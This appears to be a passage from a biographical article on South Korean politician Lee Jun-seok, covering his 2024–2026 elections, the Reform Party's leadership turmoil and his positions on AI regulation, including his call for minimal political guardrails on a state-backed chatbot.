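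Lee would probably have won even without a PPP candidate on the ballot. In a straight contest, Gong would have needed more than 57% of Han's voters to overtake him, which is unlikely for supporters of a conservative party. In the neighbouring district of Hwaseong D, where Lee Won-wook ran for the Reform Party and came third, the Democrats took 55.72% and the PPP 34.09%. Both parties did about 16 points worse in Hwaseong B. The two districts are not identical, but the figures suggest that Lee Jun-seok drew almost equally on people who would otherwise have voted for each of the big parties. Having a PPP opponent may even have helped him win over Democratic voters, since he could run against Yoon's government while Han defended it.

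Choi Jin, who heads a research institute on presidential leadership, gave a more practical explanation in The Asia Business Daily's *Constituency Analysis and Regime Judgment Strategy Led to Election Success*. He thought Lee Jun-seok had inherited much of Lee Won-wook's local organization, which would help explain how a newcomer could run such an intensive campaign at five weeks' notice.

### Three seats

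Lee was the only candidate from outside the two main parties to win a constituency in 2024 against candidates from both. Some accounts wrongly call him the only third-party candidate to win any constituency that year. Kim Jong-min, who had left the Reform Party with Lee Nak-yon, won Sejong A for the New Future Party, and Yoon Jong-o of the left-wing Progressive Party won a seat in Ulsan, but neither had a Democratic opponent.

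Lee also stood out within the Reform Party, receiving more than a quarter of the 195,147 votes cast for its 43 constituency candidates. The party won 3.62% of the party-list vote, just over the 3% then needed for proportional seats, which went to Chun Ha-ram and Lee Ju-young, a paediatrician. It had entered the election with four sitting lawmakers, all recruited from elsewhere, and came out with three new ones.

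The Reform Party's support in the list vote was narrow. In the exit poll, 13.7% of men under 30 chose the party, compared with 4.0% of women of the same age and 1.0% of people aged 70 or over. Lee's victory in Hwaseong shows that he could reach other voters when he campaigned in person, but his party had not done so nationally.

### Martial law and Her Eun-a's removal

Lee stepped down as leader on 19 May 2024, and the party elected Her Eun-a to replace him. He was an ordinary member of a three-seat party when Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December. Police blocked Lee at the gates of the National Assembly, and he argued on camera that they had no right to keep a lawmaker out. Other members climbed the fence, and the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law while Lee was still outside. Opponents later criticized him for his absence, although his vote would not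 have changed the result and he had openly opposed the declaration from the start.

Three months later, Lee told Kim Arin that he had always known Yoon to be "a very weird guy" but had never expected martial law. He defended his part in Yoon's election as choosing the lesser of two evils. On 14 December, the day the Assembly impeached Yoon, Lee said he was seriously considering a run for president. The constitutional minimum age is 40, which he would reach on 31 March 2025.

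Meanwhile, his party was having its own leadership crisis. In December, Her dismissed Kim Cheol-geun as secretary-general. Most of the Supreme Council turned against her, and she accused Lee of running the party from behind the scenes. Lee sided with her opponents. In January 2025, the council organized a recall vote, in which more than 90% of the dues-paying members who took part voted to remove her. She argued that the council had acted without authority, but in February a court declined to suspend the result. Chun became acting leader, and Lee returned as leader in July.

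The episode looks a lot like Lee's own removal as PPP leader in 2022. Unlike the PPP, the Reform Party put the question to its members. But the result left Lee's allies in full control just before the party chose a presidential candidate.

### The presidential platform

The party held that vote on 16 and 17 March, before the Constitutional Court had decided whether to remove Yoon. Lee was the only candidate, and members could vote for or against him. He got 37,046 of the 39,914 votes, or 92.81%. Turnout was 51.59%, so just under half of eligible members voted for him. The Asia Business Daily's *Reform New Party, Lee Jun-seok Selected as Presidential Candidate* reports that Ham Ik-byeong, who chaired the party's election committee, regretted that nobody else had stood and said the approval rate made the Reform Party look like one man's party.

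The court removed Yoon on 4 April, which brought the presidential election forward to 3 June. Lee began his official campaign at midnight on 12 May at a petrochemical plant in the southern city of Yeosu. His main opponents were Lee Jae Myung for the Democrats and Kim Moon-soo for the PPP. Many conservatives wanted Lee Jun-seok to withdraw in Kim's favour, but he called a merger of their campaigns "impossible", according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and criticized the PPP for choosing a man who had defended Yoon's martial law.

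His first pledge was to cut the number of government ministries from 19 to 13 and appoint three deputy prime ministers to oversee them, one each for security, strategy and social affairs. In his interview with Kim Arin, he had said that the Employment Ministry could take over much of the gender ministry's work on women's rights, and that the Unification Ministry could become part of the Foreign Ministry. He wanted a government efficiency programme run differently from Elon Musk's in the United States. But he also promised to split the health and welfare ministry in two.

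Lee's campaign booklet sets out the rest of the programme in short lines, with a QR code for the details. He explained that printing tens of millions of paper booklets no longer suited an age of AI and robots. The pledges on technology and business were:

- open data for training AI, to make South Korean language models more competitive
- a "reference country" system, under which the rules of a chosen foreign country would serve as the benchmark for easing regulation of an industry
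- a special pension for scientists, and privileges such as a fast track at airports
- more power for local governments to set corporate tax rates and the minimum wage, so that regions would compete for companies.

In Yeosu, he said he also wanted to bring factories back from abroad by letting companies keep the wage levels and labour rules they had there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Youngest Presidential Candidate Lee Junseok Urges*. This would have meant paying workers in South Korea less than the national minimum wage.

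The reference country idea is the most original of these, and it would give companies a quick answer about what they may do. But how well rules work depends on the institutions around them. A country with light regulation may rely on large damages awards to keep companies careful, and South Korea would be adopting the light regulation without the awards. Most of the programme, including the cut in ministries, also needed new laws. Lee's party held three of the Assembly's 300 seats, so as president he would have depended on the two parties he was campaigning against to pass them.

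### The debate of 27 May

In the third and last televised debate, a week before the election, Lee quoted a graphic description of sexual violence against a woman and asked Kwon Young-guk, the candidate of the small left-wing Democratic Labor Party, whether it would count as misogyny. Kwon refused to answer. The words resembled online posts for which a court had fined Lee Jae Myung's son, though Lee Jun-seok did not name him in the question.

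Civic groups and politicians condemned him for using such language on live television when families were watching. On 30 May, 21 lawmakers from the Democratic Party and four smaller parties filed a disciplinary motion in the Assembly. They argued that the remark was sexual harassment and had publicly demeaned women, in breach of election and ethics rules. The Assembly had not yet set up the ethics committee that hears such cases. Expelling a member takes 200 votes, two-thirds of the Assembly, and Lee has kept his seat.

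Lee apologized for the wording but not for raising the subject. He said he had wanted to expose a double standard in which Democrats called him a misogynist but stayed silent about misconduct on their own side. His defenders made the same point, and the conviction in the case was real. But he could have asked about it without repeating the words, and he put the question to a candidate who had nothing to do with the case. Criticism of his language then received far more attention than the alleged double standard.

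### The result

Lee Jae Myung won with 49.42% of the vote to Kim Moon-soo's 41.15%. Lee Jun-seok came third with 2,917,523 votes, or 8.34%. In the joint exit poll by the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS, his support varied sharply by age and sex.

| Age group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 37.2% | 10.3% |
| 30–39 | 25.8% | 9.3% |

Lee Jun-seok was narrowly the most popular candidate among men under 30, with Kim Moon-soo on 36.9%. Lee had told Kim Arin in March that wider support would come naturally once the campaign turned to policies. His support did widen somewhat among young women, more than doubling from the 2024 list vote, but it grew even more among young men.

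Kim and Lee Jun-seok together won about 0.07 percentage points more of the vote than Lee Jae Myung, which led some conservatives to blame Lee Jun-seok for the defeat. But Kim would have needed more than 99% of Lee Jun-seok's voters to win, and many of them had chosen Lee Jun-seok because they wanted neither main party.

Because Lee won less than 10% of the vote, he recovered neither his campaign costs nor the 300 million won deposit that each presidential candidate puts down. Under South Korea's election law, the state repays the deposit and permitted campaign costs in full to candidates who win at least 15% of the vote, and repays half to those who win between 10% and 15%. Lee would have needed about 580,000 more votes to recover half.

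## Second term as party leader, resignation and positions on AI, 2025–2026

The Reform Party elected Lee leader again on 27 July 2025, eight weeks after the presidential election. He was the only candidate, and 98.22% of the votes were in favour, according to Kwak Jae-hun of the news site Pressian. He resigned thirteen months into the two-year term.

### The local elections of June 2026

Under Lee, the party fought the local elections of 3 June 2026 as if it were a national force, putting up 192 candidates for local posts and for the parliamentary by-elections held the same day. They included Jeong I-han, who ran for mayor of Busan, the country's second-largest city. Chun Ha-ram chaired the committee that picked the candidates, and Lee Ki-in was secretary-general.

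The party's candidates won one seat, on the local council in Hwaseong, where Lee has his constituency. The voting system does little to explain the result, because local council districts elect at least two members each and a candidate can win a seat by finishing second or third. Lee had won 2.9 million votes a year earlier, but very few of his party's candidates were able to benefit from his popularity.

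Bahk reported in *Reform Party at crossroads as conservative realignment looms* (2026) that Kim Jin-wook, a professor at Shinhan University, thought the party had tried to operate as a mainstream party without widening its support. In September, Chun told reporters that the party had been "cosplaying" as a big party and needed to recover its hunger, according to Lee Jin-ha of the news site News Tomato.

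The elections also led to a quarrel with the PPP. A shortage of ballot papers had kept some people from voting, and on 9 June the PPP's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, called for a special law to hold the elections again. He blamed the shortage partly on early voting, which he wanted to replace with more days of regular voting.

Lee replied on Facebook the same day that early voting had replaced a cumbersome absentee ballot system and that it protected young people who work or study away from their registered address. He said it made no sense to condemn the loss of people's votes and then take away one of their chances to vote. He also pointed out that both main parties had agreed to early voting under Park Geun-hye. If Jang believed it enabled fraud, Lee said, he should propose a bill and prove his case at a public hearing. The Financial News quotes him as calling the PPP a "Yoon Again" party,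 after the slogan of those who want the former president back.

Lee had the stronger argument. Early voting could contribute to a shortage if officials misjudge how many people will vote on election day, but in that case they can print more ballots. The dispute also put him in open conflict with the one person whose agreement he would need for any merger with the PPP.

### The resignation

On the morning of 26 August, Lee announced his resignation as party leader at a press conference at the National Assembly. He said he had spent the three months since the elections proposing ways to strengthen and reform the party but had not won enough support, for which he blamed only himself. The party could not postpone its political timetable, he said, and he did not think it could keep to it without agreeing on a direction. He added that he should make way if he was stopping colleagues from doing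 what they wanted. He said he would stay in the party and continue to represent Dongtan 2.

The Supreme Council and the party's policy chief resigned with Lee. The party said its leaders were taking responsibility for the election defeat and other matters. *Lee Jun-seok to Step Down as Party Leader* (Lee Hae-ram, 2026) also lists the Jeong case among Lee's reasons. Jeong had been the party's candidate in one of the year's most prominent contests. Prosecutors had indicted him, while he was in custody, on a charge of staging an attack on himself. Chun later promised to go to Busan and apologize to its residents.

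Lee instead emphasized that colleagues would not follow him. The explanations are compatible, since the defeat made reform urgent and the lack of support for it would explain why he left in August rather than June. He seems to have decided late. Kim Min-ji of iNews24 reported that on 24 August he cancelled a meeting with Kim Min-seok, the new leader of the Democratic Party, about two hours before it was due to start. Chun said he had tried to talk Lee out of resigning and that Lee probably thought the party needed a shock.

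Many people took the "timetable" to mean the 2028 general election. According to Bahk, Lee had reportedly proposed that the party's best-known figures all run in southern Gyeonggi Province, around his own constituency, to build a regional base. Other senior figures preferred to run elsewhere. Lee reportedly suspected some of them of leaving open the possibility of joining the PPP later, which they denied.

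Lee Ki-in's public statement in September is good evidence for the first part of this story. He said that the southern Gyeonggi plan dated from Lee Jun-seok's leadership and that Chun had known about it then. The alleged suspicion is harder to judge. Chun's choice of district does not support it, because he wanted to run in Suncheon, in the liberal south-west, where a PPP nomination gives a candidate little help.

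### The party without Lee

Chun took over as acting leader. He called the situation the worst crisis since the party's founding and at first planned a convention to elect a successor. On 7 September, after consulting local branches, he proposed an emergency committee instead. The party's charter did not provide for one, so he put the change to a vote of all members, who approved it by a large majority.

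On 14 September Chun appointed Lee Ki-in to chair the committee until 27 July 2027, when Lee Jun-seok's term would have ended. Cho Eung-cheon, one of the former Democrats who had stayed after the failed merger of 2024, had also been mentioned for the post. News Tomato quotes Chun as saying that Lee Ki-in could start work immediately. Kim Cheol-geun, Lee Jun-seok's former aide, objected that the two men who had managed the June campaign were now in charge of repairing the damage. The complaint was fair, but such a small party had few experienced people to choose from.

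Lee Ki-in announced his first reforms three days later. Kim Min-ji (2026), in *천하람도 예외 없다⋯이기인, 취임 3일 만에 개혁신당 '전면 쇄신'*, sets them out:

- Past and present party leaders, and the top ten names on the 2024 party list, may not stand for proportional seats in the next general election. They must run in constituencies.
- The top places on the list go to outside experts, in science and technology among other fields.
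- The party concentrates its people and money on southern Gyeonggi, from Hwaseong and Suwon to Pyeongtaek, where many semiconductor and research workers live.

The first rule affected both of Lee Jun-seok's colleagues in the Assembly, Chun and Lee Ju-young, who hold proportional seats. Lee Ki-in told them to find districts in southern Gyeonggi and said he would reject Chun's application to run the party's branch in Suncheon. He had not discussed any of this with Chun, who had appointed him that week.

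He had not consulted Lee Jun-seok either. According to another of Kim Min-ji's reports, he took the resignation to mean that members should make their own decisions, and said that reporting back to Lee would repeat the old mistake. But he also promised to complete the reforms Lee had wanted, so Lee's main proposal became party policy within a month of his resignation, without his having to argue for it.

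Chun had been building support in Suncheon since the 2020 general election and publicly refused to move. On 29 October the committee gave way and asked the party's next leaders to confirm his nomination there early. Lee Ju-young accepted a post in Suwon, and Lee Ki-in said that everyone except Chun would still follow the Gyeonggi strategy. He was still chairing the committee at that point, with a target of ten seats in 2028, up from the party's current three.

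### Talk of a merger

Political observers told Bahk that an early merger with the PPP was unlikely but that the Reform Party might not last until 2028 on its own. Kim Jin-wook believed the party was "heading toward a merger" and would struggle to function without Lee, even if it kept its name. He compared Lee to a company founder who has left the management and may still hold a stake. Hong Hyeong-sik, director of the polling firm Hangil Research, also expected "an extremely difficult road", because the party had produced no other figure as well known as Lee. He thought a merger could become a way out, or that the party could join forces with PPP dissidents if the PPP split.

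The party denies any such plan, and Chun said on 31 August that nobody in it was working towards a merger. *천하람 "합당 추진 인물 없어⋯홀로서기 제3지대 지킬 것"* (Kim Min-ji, 2026) quotes his remark that such rumours had come up thousands of times around each election. He has a point, as people made the same prediction when Lee left the PPP in 2023. But the party then had an election months away and a leader who could win a seat, whereas it now has a caretaker in charge and no general election until 2028.

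Conservatives outside the party kept inviting Lee to join them. Oh Se-hoon, whose 2021 campaign for mayor of Seoul had helped make Lee well known, said on 7 October that conservative unity was essential and should include both Lee and Han Dong-hoon. The PPP had expelled Han, its former leader, in January 2026, and he had won a by-election in Busan as an independent. Lee's old mentor, Yoo Seong-min, proposed a similar alliance. Lee rejected the proposal on 26 October, saying political values and philosophy mattered more than personalities, according to the business daily Edaily.

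In a radio interview with Channel A on 2 November, Lee agreed that Oh was right to stress unity, but asked why he would discuss a merger or alliance with Oh rather than with Jang or the PPP's floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sik. Lee was pointing out that a mayor cannot commit the PPP to anything, and he left open how he would respond if Jang called him.

The next day, PPP lawmaker Yoon Sang-hyun called for an alliance of Oh, Han, Lee and Jang. But Jang was still keeping his distance from Han's return to the party, and Kim Jin-wook saw Lee and Han's potential rivalry for the presidency as a further obstacle. The two could still help each other, since Hong found that Lee is stronger among voters in their twenties and thirties and Han among older women.

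### Deepfakes and the AI Basic Act

Lee sits on the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, which handles most AI legislation. His best-known early statement on AI was about deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI. In August 2024, Korean media found Telegram chatrooms where boys and men shared deepfake pornography of hundreds of their classmates, teachers and fellow soldiers. Lee said the risk had been exaggerated and warned against "overregulation".

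Harvard Magazine contrasts his response with Korean women's argument that the chatrooms were another result of long-standing, structural misogyny. In its profile, the episode raises the question of whether he is willing to empathize with experiences unlike his own. Lee could have been right that the coverage overstated the scale, and laws that follow a scandal often reach too far. But hundreds of victims are a serious problem whatever the true total, and "exaggerated" was a poor first response to them. South Korea made it a crime that year to view sexually explicit deepfakes.

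The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of very powerful systems and of systems that could seriously affect people's rights. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

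The science and ICT committee passed the bill on 26 November 2024, after lawmakers from both main parties merged 19 proposals into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lee's warning about deepfake rules does not show whether he supports the Act. Its supporters say that 80–90% of it promotes industry, while many companies call it a burden, so an opponent of heavy regulation could reasonably support or oppose it.

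### The hackathon and the Gemini post

In March 2026 Lee applied to enter a software contest in Seoul called "Heukbaek Developer: The Hackathon". In a video for the organizers he held up his Harvard diploma, said that some of the Assembly's 300 members could code and added, "That person is me." According to the Financial News' *Lee Jun-seok says, "Is Harvard computer science that easy?"* (2026), the organizers put entrants into random teams of two to four, who had one night and two days to build a product. One prize went to the team with the highest sales over the following week, and another to the project that gained the most "stars", or endorsements, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

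It was good publicity for a politician whose claim to understand technology is based on a 2007 degree and three years as a programmer. Some people online replied that AI now writes code by itself, and others said they would rather see Ahn Cheol-soo, Lee's old opponent in Nowon, who founded a computer security company. Lee also said in the video that his party had "a huge number of agents and servers running in the background". The June results were discouraging if he hoped that AI agents could make up for a thin party organization.

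On 21 October Lee Jun-seok called it absurd that President Lee Jae Myung had cited Google's AI model Gemini to rebut critics, who had argued that it was unconstitutional for the heads of two law enforcement agencies to attend cabinet meetings. He noted that the president had complained about Gemini's odd answers a few months earlier. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, Lee Jun-seok suggested that Gemini should take over as president, since it had no criminal record and did not swear.

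There is a sound point behind the jokes. A chatbot can help someone find a legal argument, but its agreement doesn't give the argument more authority, and a president has lawyers to consult. The jibes about his record are irrelevant to who may attend a cabinet meeting.

### "AI for Everyone"

Lee's most developed argument about AI concerns "AI for Everyone" (모두의 AI), a free public service that runs on South Korean models. Three consortia, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, are building it, and the government plans to launch it on 15 December 2026. In July, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, presented it as a way to secure the country's "AI sovereignty" and said the state would carry the early risks and withdraw once the market could support itself (Choi Ki-chang, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*).

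On 1 December Lee Jun-seok wrote on Facebook that he had met all three consortia, and that the service should apply the lowest level of guardrails (restrictions that make a model refuse or limit an answer) to questions about politics and society. He predicted that everyone from journalists to students would start by asking the service to assess the president's economic policy. If it replied that it could not answer, he argued, that reply alone would settle the public's opinion of the whole project (Lee Won-yul, 2026, *이준석 “정치서 입 닫는 AI, 중국으로 충분…눈치 볼 이유 없다”*).

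The companies had told him they wanted "appropriate" guardrails. Lee thought this was a trap for them, because once they decided what was appropriate, they would have to apply a standard they had never wanted in the middle of a political fight. The government had reportedly given them no guidelines, so they had no reason to be nervous. He wrote that China already has AI that goes silent on politics.

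He was more cautious about the technology and could not promise how good the Korean models would become. He thought the project's value lay in giving people across society experience of using AI rather than in benchmark scores, which was why the first impression mattered so much to him. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, announced the launch date that day and said the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions and would be free.

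Lee is right about the damage a refusal would do. If a government-backed service declines to assess the president, people will suspect censorship even if a nervous engineer made the decision. The lack of official guidelines doesn't remove that danger, because companies that depend on a government programme may avoid offending the president without being told to.

But answering will not get the companies out of politics either. A model that assesses economic policy has to select some figures and critics over others, and users who dislike the result will blame the company. With fewer guardrails, people would argue about how well the service answers rather than whether it answers. This is still an improvement, since people can check and dispute an answer.

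False claims are a harder case. During the 2025 presidential campaign, people spread fake pictures of Lee Jae Myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong and a false claim that Chinese nationals could vote. Lee Jun-seok asked for the lowest level of guardrails rather than none, which leaves room to block fabricated images. Users will also ask the service whether early voting is rigged, a question on which he has insisted on evidence for much of the year.
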